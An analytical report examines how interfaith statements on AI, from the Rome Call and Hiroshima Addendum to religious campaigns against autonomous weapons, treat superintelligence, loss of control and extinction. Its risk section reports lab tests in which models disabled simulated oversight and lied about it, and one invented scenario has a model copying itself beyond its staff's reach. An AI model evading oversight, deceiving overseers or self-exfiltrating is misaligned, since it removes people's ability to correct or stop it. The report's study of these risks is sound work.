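# How interfaith statements on AI treat advanced AI and catastrophic risk

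## What to look for in an interfaith statement on AI

An interfaith statement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text that representatives of two or more religions sign or issue together. Religious leaders have been signing such texts since the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which began at the Vatican in 2020 and has since drawn signatures from eleven religions. In most of them, the signatories ask companies and governments to respect human dignity and treat people fairly. Some also cover AI that outperforms people, machines that nobody can stop, or human extinction. The texts vary widely in how much space they give these larger dangers.

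A single church's teaching on AI differs from an interfaith statement because the church can argue from its own doctrine. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists many such teachings, including principles from the Southern Baptist Convention, guiding principles from the Latter-day Saints and a letter that the Catholic bishops of the United States sent to Congress in 2025. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of papal teaching, is another example. People who draft an interfaith statement need wording that every participant can sign, so the wording depends on who takes part. A Buddhist delegation would have had trouble, for example, with the belief that people bear the "image and likeness of our Creator", which was the starting point for Jewish and Christian leaders who met in Rome in October 2025, according to Christian Daily's *'AI must remain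 under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*.

Some statements are mixed, meaning that scientists, campaigners or other lay people largely wrote them but they have religious signatories or come out of a religious setting. The Rome Declaration of July 2026, for example, came out of a gathering in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers among the participants, along with former heads of state and religious leaders. A sentence about extinction in a mixed statement may reflect what AI researchers believe more than what any religion teaches, so it matters who drafted the text, who signed it and whom the signatories represent. Kristine Torjesen, president of BioLogos, a think tank on faith and science, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, both signed the October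 2025 statement, but they represent different constituencies.

### Four risks, and the harms already here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all people at most or all intellectual tasks. The two count here as one risk, although strictly they are levels of ability and the danger lies in their consequences. Researchers are worried in 2026 because AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that this will dramatically accelerate progress before 2030. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human work.

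Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this can happen only if a system is able to undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory tests, where models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative. Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

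An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. It doesn't require superintelligence, only a sensor and a program that somebody trusts too much. The International Committee of the Red Cross's (ICRC) *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes such weapons as "already a reality". ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly warned in August 2026 that a race toward greater autonomy had begun.

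Human extinction is the most extreme of the four and the hardest to argue for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates it from two other permanent outcomes: a collapse of civilisation from which survivors could never recover, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, in which people might still live comfortably. Because people are spread across the planet and can adapt, an argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not enough. Some experts nonetheless think extinction is a plausible outcome of losing control of AI, and they worry about it because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

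Readers of religious texts need to distinguish these outcomes, because a sentence about one is easily mistaken for a sentence about another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that a permanent loss of control might lead to humanity's complete marginalisation rather than its extinction. "Catastrophic risk" is the wider term for the chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to and including extinction.

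Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation, lost work and harm to children. The evidence for many of them is much firmer than the evidence for catastrophe. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) finds that the use of AI in scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery is well documented, though there is little systematic data on how common these uses are. The 2026 edition also narrows its scope to risks from the most capable general-purpose models. It drops the 2025 edition's treatment of bias, privacy and environmental impact, leaving these to other assessments, including one by a UN scientific panel. Religious drafters don't divide the subject this way, and a single page of an interfaith statement may deal with both biased software and superintelligence.

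### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

Decades ago, computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried about machines slipping out of human control. Extinction entered the general public debate on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which is why DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) led with the executives.

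The short preamble explains that the organisers chose the format because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted each expert to see how many others shared that concern. Critics replied that the warning drew attention away from harms people could already document, and some suspected the companies of advertising how powerful their products were. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had asked governments and industry to address the immediate risks, among which he listed misinformation and malicious use, and also to confront the threat to human existence.

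If an interfaith statement doesn't mention extinction from AI, its date helps explain why. In 2020, few people outside a small research field discussed the risk. By 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a warning about it, so drafters who left it out that year probably knew about it, though they may have had good reasons for the omission.

### Two meanings of human control

Signatories agree most easily that AI must remain under human control, but this phrase also causes the most trouble in these texts because it is ambiguous. It can mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, or that people can still stop the system, whether or not anyone approves its individual decisions.

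Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, illustrate the distinction well with the images of a gate and a switch. A human is a gate when the system cannot reach a decision without that person's contribution, and a switch when the system runs by default but the person can override or halt it. A single car may use both, waiting for the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate) but choosing its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). In an emergency it brakes too fast for either, so people can only set limits on its behaviour beforehand. Baum and Laux add that a person in either role also needs the information, ability and authority to intervene effectively.

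The first meaning has a long history in the debate on weapons, where campaigners and the Red Cross use the phrase "meaningful human control" to demand that a person understand and decide each use of force. Even in that debate, a person's approval alone is not enough. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) argues that control is meaningful only if the weapon is adequately predictable and reliable, since an officer who cannot foresee what a weapon will do has not really decided anything.

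The second meaning is used in the debate on advanced AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a switch that is still on the wall but no longer works.

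An invented example shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose leaders of several religions sign the following:

> No machine may decide over a person's life, liberty or livelihood. A human being must make every such decision and must answer for it.

A bank complies with this requirement if an officer reviews and signs every loan refusal, and so does an army if an officer chooses every target. Suppose an AI company uses a new model internally to write software and help design the next model. The model makes no decisions about anyone's life, liberty or livelihood. One night it copies itself to servers outside the company, and the staff cannot shut the copies down. The company has still complied with the text, because the signatories clearly and strictly required human control over decisions about people's lives but did not require that humans be able to contain an AI system or shut it down.

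Someone who must approve every decision can stop the system by refusing, but only when decisions reach them. The danger in a loss of control comes from actions that nobody submitted for approval. The reverse case, in which people can turn a system off but don't approve each of its decisions, is usually harmless, as with a spam filter.

AI researchers also use the word "control" loosely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews the definitions of loss of control in the AI literature and finds no consensus that policymakers could work with. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write about loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. They propose defining it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. Religious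 leaders write "AI must remain under human control" as a demand, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki list "Humans will remain in control" among the objections to their argument, as a comfortable assumption they need to answer.

The surrounding sentences usually make clear which meaning the signatories intended. The abstract of the Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), which Jewish and Christian leaders signed that October, uses the phrase "under responsible human control". The word "responsible" suggests the first meaning, a person who answers for a decision. But the signatories also oppose building superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public", and "controllable" can hardly mean that a person approves decisions one at a time.

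### A scale for reading the texts

The scale in the table below is this report's own, and no religious body or research group uses it. It applies to each of the four risks separately, because signatories can be specific about weapons but say nothing about the other risks. The sample sentences are invented, and all of them are about loss of control.

| Grade | Test | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
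| Absent | No words in the text refer to the risk | "A doctor must confirm every diagnosis." |
| Alluded to | The words could refer to the risk but also have a milder reading | "AI must remain under human control." |
| Named | The words have no milder reading | "People may one day be unable to stop an advanced AI system." |
| Named with a specific demand | The signatories also ask someone to do, or to refrain from, something that outsiders could check | "Governments must prohibit AI systems that people cannot shut down." |

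The 2023 Statement on AI Risk calls reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority", which doesn't oblige anyone to do anything in particular. The Jewish and Christian leaders name superintelligence and call for a red line, meaning a kind of AI development or use that signatories want prohibited. Their conditions leave many questions open, such as who would certify that the public wants superintelligence. But a company that developed it without asking anyone would clearly have crossed the line.

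A demand counts for more than a mention because it is harder to agree on. The UN's negotiations on autonomous weapons illustrate this. Governments had discussed the subject for more than ten years when 128 states met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the relevant convention, which works by consensus. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The United States and Russia would not accept a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Every delegation could accept two more years of drafting, with the decision on whether the result will be binding left until the end. If the conference had only been asked to express concern, the disagreement might never have shown.

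Religious leaders, too, probably find it easier to express concern than to ask for a prohibition, though they have no military interests to protect. A signatory can endorse "concern about advanced AI" without taking a side in any dispute, but asking for a prohibition means disagreeing publicly with the companies building it, perhaps with the signatory's own government, and possibly with congregants who work in the industry. A demand also gives outsiders something to check against later events.

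The grades measure only a statement's content, not whether its demands are wise or whether anyone in power read it. A statement that deals only with the exploitation of children is not worse for scoring "absent" four times.

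## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and its signing by eleven religions

Only one of the five people who first signed the Rome Call, in Rome on 28 February 2020, represented a religion. He was Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies ethical questions about human life. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists the other four, who came from Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The Academy and the Italian government had drafted the text with technology companies, according to Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*, a Religion News Service report. Leaders of other religions signed in 2023 and 2024, so they accepted a text written before they were involved.

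### What the signatories asked for in 2020

Most of the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) concerns fair treatment. The *Rome Call* starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and asks that algorithms not discriminate and that people know when they are dealing with a machine. A long section on education covers school curricula, offline services for the elderly and help for people with disabilities. The text ends with six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

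The Rome Call uses the word "risk" once, when it calls for new regulation, above all of technologies that pose "a higher risk of impacting human rights", such as facial recognition. This example was sensible in 2020, but it shows what kind of danger the signatories had in mind. Facial recognition threatens people's rights when it does exactly what a government or company wants, without anyone losing control of it.

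The word "control" doesn't appear in the Rome Call, and the closest principles are responsibility and reliability. *The call*, a page on the Rome Call's website, explains responsibility as meaning that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". A company could satisfy this by naming an accountable executive, even if that executive approved none of the system's decisions and had no means of stopping it.

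The reliability principle comes a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk, since a system that ignores an instruction to shut down is not working reliably. But a system can also reliably pursue the wrong goal. Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026) paraphrases the principle as a demand for "consistent, accurate, and trustworthy results", which is how most software buyers would understand it.

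The Rome Call proposes a "duty of explanation" that would cover the "purpose and objectives" of algorithmic agents as well as the criteria by which they decide, though it asks people only to "consider some form of" this duty. Researchers who worry about loss of control also want to know a system's objectives, because they fear it may have objectives that nobody intended. The Rome Call proposes the duty for a different reason, so that individuals can understand the logic behind a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan.

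### "Gradually replaced", and a tool for peace

Two passages in the Rome Call address concerns other than fairness. The introduction expresses hope for a future in which people and nature remain central to the development of digital technology, "supported rather than gradually replaced by technologies that behave like rational actors". It adds that these technologies are in no way human.

This sentence was almost certainly not meant, in 2020, as a warning against something like recursive self-improvement. A reader in 2026 could take it as one, because it literally concerns who is at the centre of technological development, and AI systems now do some of the work of AI research. But the summary on the Call's website refers to the "gradual replacement of people in the workplace", which is a worry about jobs. The Rome Call home page says more broadly that technology should serve human genius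 and creativity instead of replacing them, but this still falls well short of describing AI that outperforms everyone.

On the scale introduced earlier, the passage only alludes to advanced AI, and the organisers prefer the milder reading. It doesn't describe loss of control, because people replaced by machines may be poor, idle or unhappy and still be able to switch the machines off.

The second passage is about peace. The signatories want AI systems that act as "tools to build and maintain international peace", and they say that robust digital security must accompany the development of such systems. Security is the only condition they attach, and an autonomous weapon that was well protected against hackers would meet it. The Call does not mention weapons, armies, the use of force or human extinction.

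### Sixteen signatures in Hiroshima

Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican in January 2023. Pope Francis received them and called it "not acceptable" to entrust a decision about someone's life and future to an algorithm (Francis, 2023, *The life and future of a human being must not be left*). This is the first meaning of human control, in which a person has to make the decision. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction four months after the signing.

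The larger signing took place in Hiroshima on 9 and 10 July 2024. The Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. Those who joined the three Abrahamic religions included Buddhist, Hindu, Sikh, Shinto, Confucian, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í representatives. The Academy organised the event with the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and Religions for Peace Japan.

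The Vatican also claims in its press release that the Call now represents "most people on the planet", because 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religion and leaders of all the major religions have signed. This doesn't follow, since few of those people chose the sixteen signatories or have heard of the Call, and most religions have no single leader who could sign for all their members. The signatures do show that religious leaders with very different beliefs found nothing in the text they had to reject.

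The Vatican account of the first day in Hiroshima quotes nine speakers, including executives from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, and none of them mentions weapons, loss of control or extinction. Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz spoke of AI strengthening faith in God, and a UN food official spoke of farming. Hiroshima would have been a natural place to raise catastrophic risk. The organisers chose the city because it shows what destructive technology can do, and a survivor of the atomic bomb spoke before the signing. The 2023 statement had already compared the danger of extinction from AI with nuclear war. The first day's programme also included a session on the risks and opportunities of AI, with a scholar of peace studies and a theoretical physicist among the speakers.

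Religion News Service reported that participants talked about how AI could help build peace "rather than focus on AI's potential apocalyptic threat". This emphasis appears to have been deliberate. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told the agency that the people of Hiroshima had "turned the narrative around" and that the Call's signatories hoped to do the same for AI.

### The Hiroshima Addendum

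On the first day, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, presented an addendum on generative AI. The Vatican had announced in June that the addendum would become "an integral part" of the Rome Call, so the leaders who signed the next day presumably accepted it too. The table compares the six principles in the 2020 text with their new versions in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*.

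| Principle | Rome Call, 2020 | Hiroshima Addendum, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must, in principle, be explainable | Users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that everyone can benefit | Generative tools must respect different cultures, traditions and languages |
| Responsibility ("accountability" in 2024) | People who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and transparently | Standards must certify where digital content comes from, and people need a reliable way to trace its history |
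| Impartiality | AI must not create bias or act on it | Generated content must not perpetuate or amplify existing biases |
| Reliability | AI systems must be able to work reliably | Reliability and robustness need special attention because of the systems' social impact |
| Security and privacy | AI systems must work securely and respect users' privacy | Protecting users is crucial given the "great power of these systems" |

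Transparency changed from explaining why a system had reached its result, in 2020, to showing whether a machine had made a picture, in 2024. Responsibility changed more. It had been a duty on the people who build and deploy AI, and it became a demand to certify the origin of images, video and audio. The drafters say in closing that developers, suppliers and users must be responsible, but they don't say what for.

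The last two rows are the closest to concerns about advanced AI. Engineers use "robustness" to mean a system's ability to behave as intended in unusual conditions, and a robust system would be less likely to escape control, but the Addendum gives no detail on this. The final row presents "great power" as a reason to protect users' security and privacy, and its wording does not suggest systems that could overpower people.

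The Addendum addresses present harms better than the 2020 Call does. It cites misinformation during the pandemic and recent elections, and an outsider can check whether a company labels its images much more easily than whether it "considers the needs of all human beings". But the Addendum mentions none of the four larger risks, and it lacks even the Call's allusion to people being replaced.

This omission is harder to explain than the original's because Benanti presented the Addendum thirteen months after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the warning about extinction, and someone in his job is unlikely to have missed it. The Addendum's narrow subject does not fully explain the omission either. Those three companies were building generative models, so the Addendum covers largely the same technology that had prompted the warning.

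### Pope Francis asks for a ban on autonomous weapons

At the same meeting, Archbishop Paglia read aloud a message from the pope, *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (Francis, 2024). Francis asked participants to join him in reminding the world that it was urgent to reconsider lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". He added that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The message gets the highest grade on the scale because Francis named a risk and made a specific demand.

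Francis was quoting his own speech to G7 leaders on 14 June 2024, almost four weeks before the signing. The organisers could therefore have known about the demand, although they may have finished the Addendum by then. They could also have issued the demand separately, as other interfaith groups have done in campaigns against these weapons.

The rest of the message is about human control. Francis says a machine can choose among options by applying criteria or statistics, but only a person can decide, because deciding takes wisdom about what matters. He warns that people would face "a future without hope" if they had to depend on the choices of machines, and he asks for "proper human control" over those choices. His warning could describe a world in which people have permanently lost their influence, but it also fits a court that leaves its sentencing to software. Francis therefore alludes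 to loss of control but doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction.

The message carried the pope's authority but did not bind the other participants. On the second day, the four organising partners presented another document, the Hiroshima Appeal. According to the Vatican's press release, the Appeal repeated that AI should be used only for the good of humanity and the planet, and urged the international community to resolve conflicts peacefully and bring all armed conflicts to an immediate end. The press release mentions no demand about AI weapons.

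### A text that everyone can sign

To the complaint that they left out the largest dangers, the organisers can reasonably reply that the Call has a different purpose. One of the 2020 speeches on the Rome Call website describes it as a first attempt to set out ethical criteria with common values and so help develop "a common language". That language has to be usable by a software company, a Shinto delegation and a rabbinate. Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped coordinate the Hiroshima event, told Religion News Service that religions discussing theology together "will never get out of it alive", but that they can all sit at the table to do something for humanity. He said it was difficult just to get Muslim and Jewish representatives to the same table in July 2024.

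If this reply is right, stronger wording would have driven away signatories. A red line probably would have, because a company is unlikely to sign a prohibition on something it is building or hopes to sell. A sentence of concern is less likely to have done so, since the heads of three leading AI companies had already signed one about extinction. The organisers' announcements name different companies as supporters (Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce), and these may be more cautious. Still, the need for company signatures explains the lack of a prohibition much better than it explains the lack of any mention of catastrophic risk.

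The religious signatories seem even less likely to have been an obstacle, at least on weapons. Religions can oppose machines that pick their own targets without agreeing on theology. The four organisers also called for an end to all armed conflicts during a war in Gaza, although a general demand is easier to agree on than one that singles out a government or a weapon. In June 2026, Religions for Peace put autonomous weapons and "meaningful human control" on the agenda of its international council. Its discussion paper reprints the Rome Call's six principles alongside questions about lethal decisions, but none of the principles mentions autonomous weapons or meaningful human control.

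The reply also depends on the Call achieving something with its breadth. When Salesforce joined, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said that the aim was to translate ethics into practice, beyond stating abstract principles (Pontifical Academy for Life, *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics*, 2025). There is little evidence that the Call has done this. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, finds that turning the Call's principles into concrete design methods is still a significant challenge. When IBM (2024) renewed its commitment in Hiroshima, it offered as proof of its ethical approach a set of principles and an ethics board that it dated to 2018, two years before it signed the Call. It also mentioned its watsonx platform and its Granite language models. Rossi was candid about the commercial side, saying that clients increasingly want reassurance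 about bias, discrimination and privacy. The Call covers those subjects, so a company can offer its signature as part of that reassurance without addressing the risks of more advanced systems.

The Call is still worth having as a minimum standard that eleven religions and several large companies accept, and the organisers can raise harder questions elsewhere. The Academy has begun to do so, holding a meeting in October 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the meeting that AI developers admit "there's a good chance that every human being will die" if they succeed in building superhuman machines. A month earlier, the pope had said that people should take concerns about AI going rogue seriously,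 according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

The organisers have not added these concerns to the Call. They extended it to a new technology with an addendum in 2024, but the news on its website since then reports only new signatories, partnerships and conferences, and no second addendum. In May 2026, Pegoraro said that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today" (Rome Call, *Archbishop Pegoraro*, 2026).

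Pope Leo XIV identified a different gap in his address to the October meeting, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the most urgent need may be for institutions that can put them into practice, with independent oversight and clear accountability. The Rome Call has a foundation that promotes it and a website on which signatories "commit to follow and comply" with the six principles. But in the text they signed, they only "express their desire to work together" to promote the principles, and nobody has the job of checking whether they do.

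## The interfaith campaign against autonomous weapons

Peace groups began collecting religious leaders' signatures for a ban on autonomous weapons six years before the Rome Call. They belonged to a largely secular movement, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched on 28 April 2013. The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mainly Protestant and Orthodox churches, took up the subject the same year. Its assembly asked governments to support banning robotic weapons that "select and strike targets without human intervention", as the council recalls in *Religious leaders urge a ban on fully autonomous weapons*. The Vatican's envoy to the UN in Geneva addressed the first meeting of government experts on these weapons in May 2014, according to Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014).

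### The first declaration, 2014

The first interfaith text was the *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It came from PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that had co-founded the campaign, and Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace movement. PAX's *Interfaith declaration* (2014) includes a call for signatures dated 1 February 2014. The two groups launched the text at the UN in Geneva on 13 November, when diplomats were about to decide whether to keep discussing these weapons. PAX reported that more than 70 religious leaders and organisations had signed by then, including Archbishop Desmond Tutu.

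Six months later, the list of signatories in PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) had grown to more than 100 people and about thirty organisations. Nearly all the individuals were Christians, ranging from the Catholic patriarchs of Jerusalem and Baghdad to local pastors in Kansas and Oklahoma. The exceptions included a Dutch rabbi, a Buddhist monk in Geneva and the head of a Muslim foundation in London. A representative of the Moscow Patriarchate signed, although Russia later became one of the main opponents of a treaty. Religions for Peace also signed, and its Japanese branch helped organise the Hiroshima signing of the Rome Call ten years after the declaration's launch.

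Any human rights group could have written much of the declaration. The signatories predict that the weapons will be unable to distinguish combatants from civilians or understand people's intentions, and that leaders will go to war more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. Their most religious argument is about guilt. They write that a robot "does not feel guilt or regret" and cannot be imprisoned, and that no programmer, manufacturer or commander could be legally responsible for what the weapon did.

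This last step is the weakest, because legislators can change who is legally responsible. A US senator proposed roughly that in June 2026, in a bill about "ultimate human responsibility" for autonomous weapons. But a commander imprisoned for an attack he didn't choose may not have done what he is being punished for. Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria who signed the declaration, put the problem better at a meeting in Geneva in 2024, when he asked "who is responsible to carry this sin" if a machine kills without human control.

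The 2014 signatories compare autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, as something people will wish they had prevented. They also recall religious leaders' work against landmines and cluster munitions. In April 2008, Muslim, Sikh, Jewish and Christian leaders called for a ban on cluster munitions in a joint letter published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB 2008). Governments adopted a treaty the following month. Those campaigners could point to people whom cluster munitions had already maimed, whereas the 2014 signatories wanted governments to give up weapons that, by their own account, did "not yet exist", and whose military value nobody could yet estimate.

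### A person reduced to numbers

The next text, *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity*, came in February 2021 from the World Council of Churches, Pax Christi Northern California and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation. According to the British think tank Ekklesia, it urged people never to reduce a human being to "a set of numbers". It also warned that machine learning tends to reproduce existing biases, which harms vulnerable people most, and that police forces and border guards could also use autonomous weapons.

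These are two separate objections. Bias is a fault that engineers may be able to reduce. The objection about numbers would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because the weapon would still kill people for matching a pattern in its data.

In May 2023, another group of organisations developed the second objection under the name "digital dehumanisation". Pax Christi International's *"Protect Us All" from this Threat to Humanity* explains the term as reducing people to data points for automated attacks. Fifteen organisations endorsed this statement, which the World Council of Churches published. Six were from New Zealand, several were secular, and Soka Gakkai was the only clearly non-Christian religious body. The signatories wrote that armies were already using increasingly autonomous weapons, and no longer described the weapons as hypothetical.

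The campaigners also claimed that many AI scientists largely share the conviction that "machines will never have human consciousness or awareness". This claim is an unnecessary risk, because "never" is a strong prediction on a question that scientists and philosophers have not settled. The case against the weapons doesn't depend on that prediction, since nobody can hold today's weapons to account, whether or not future machines have feelings.

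The table includes a fourth text, a letter to the US Congress, because it shows how the demand became more exact over twelve years.

| Text | Addressee | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaith Declaration, 2014 | All governments | Join the international debate and work towards a ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons |
| *A Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity*, 2021 | UN member states and "all people of goodwill" | Commit to keeping meaningful human control over the use of force |
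| Interfaith statement, 2023 | UN member states and people who shape policy | Ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate weapons with limited autonomy |
| Letter of April 2026 | Leaders of the Armed Services committees in the US Congress | Pass a law requiring a person to approve each strike on a target that AI recommends |

All four get the highest grade on the scale for autonomous weapons, though the 2021 text only barely does. The 2023 demand is the easiest to defend of the three addressed to governments in general, because it permits missile-defense systems, which have to react faster than a person can and don't aim at people.

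### Dialogues at the UN in Geneva

Fadahunsi asked his question about sin on 27 August 2024, at a side event during a week of UN talks on autonomous weapons. The World Council of Churches hosted the event, with support from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Bahá'í speakers addressed about 40 participants. Fadahunsi based his argument on the commandment against killing, while Hayley Ramsay-Jones of Soka Gakkai spoke mostly about algorithmic bias. Raza Shah Khan, who runs a peace organisation in Pakistan, asked states to work towards a legally binding instrument. Seven weeks earlier, at the Hiroshima signing of the Rome Call, Pope Francis had asked for a ban on the use of such weapons.

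UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held an interfaith meeting on 12 June 2026. Its *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026) lists a panel of a Dominican priest, a diplomat from the World Jewish Congress, the deputy director of an Islamic foundation, a Buddhist nun, a Hindu swami and the vice chancellor of an Indian university named after the founder of Sikhism. The Vatican's envoy gave opening remarks. The meeting included a wider range of religions than had signed any of the campaign's texts in significant numbers.

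UNIDIR also wanted the panel to cover a wider subject, AI throughout the military domain, and to look for "a potentially unifying narrative" that could inform negotiations between governments. The agenda was opening remarks and a 75-minute discussion, with no text to adopt, so none of the panellists had to decide whether to support a ban. A meeting like this can still be useful to diplomats, some of whom would never attend an event organised by campaigners, but it puts no pressure on a government that opposes a treaty.

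### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The newest demand followed a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US military but prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and the company refused on the second day. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

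In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November Morse thought the court would probably agree (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

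Three religious figures sided with Anthropic in an April article for Deseret News: Paolo Benanti, the friar who had presented the Hiroshima Addendum; Yasir Qadhi, an American Muslim scholar; and Amichai Lau-Lavie, a rabbi in New York. They argue that the moral weight of killing remains when people delegate the decision to machines, but that by delegating it "we ensure that no one actually bears it". They add that bearing this weight also has a practical use, because it holds people back from killing.

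Their other argument is about conscience. They compare Anthropic's refusal to that of Quakers who would not fight, and they fear that religious organisations will not dare to refuse anything if a government can ruin a company for refusing. The comparison is a bit strained, since a conscientious objector usually isn't selling anything to the army. They seem aware of this, and write that technology companies deserve scrutiny and that people must sometimes defend the conscience of flawed actors. They also disclose that one of them was writing from a shelter, where defence systems that use AI were helping to keep him alive.

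### Twenty signatures and a defence bill

On 17 April 2026 twenty people wrote to the leaders of the Senate and House Armed Services committees. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy, published the letter and probably organised it. The signatories refer to the "recent controversy" over military AI but don't take Anthropic's side. They write that elected representatives should decide when a machine may kill, not a contractor, a technology executive or a cabinet secretary acting alone.

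The signatories ask for a "human-in-the-loop" law, as weapons specialists call it. A person would have to examine any target that AI recommends, confirm that striking it complies with the laws of war and explicitly authorise the attack. The signatories would allow exceptions for emergencies and for systems such as missile defence, where delay is dangerous. The exception for "emergency situations" is broad and undefined, so commanders in a war could claim it every day.

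The religious argument takes up less of the letter than the argument about law. The signatories say that taking a life is a grave act in every great faith and that nobody may delegate the decision to a machine. They then argue that the Pentagon's existing policy is inadequate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase they consider deliberately vague, and it allows waivers. The defence secretary can also change it without asking Congress.

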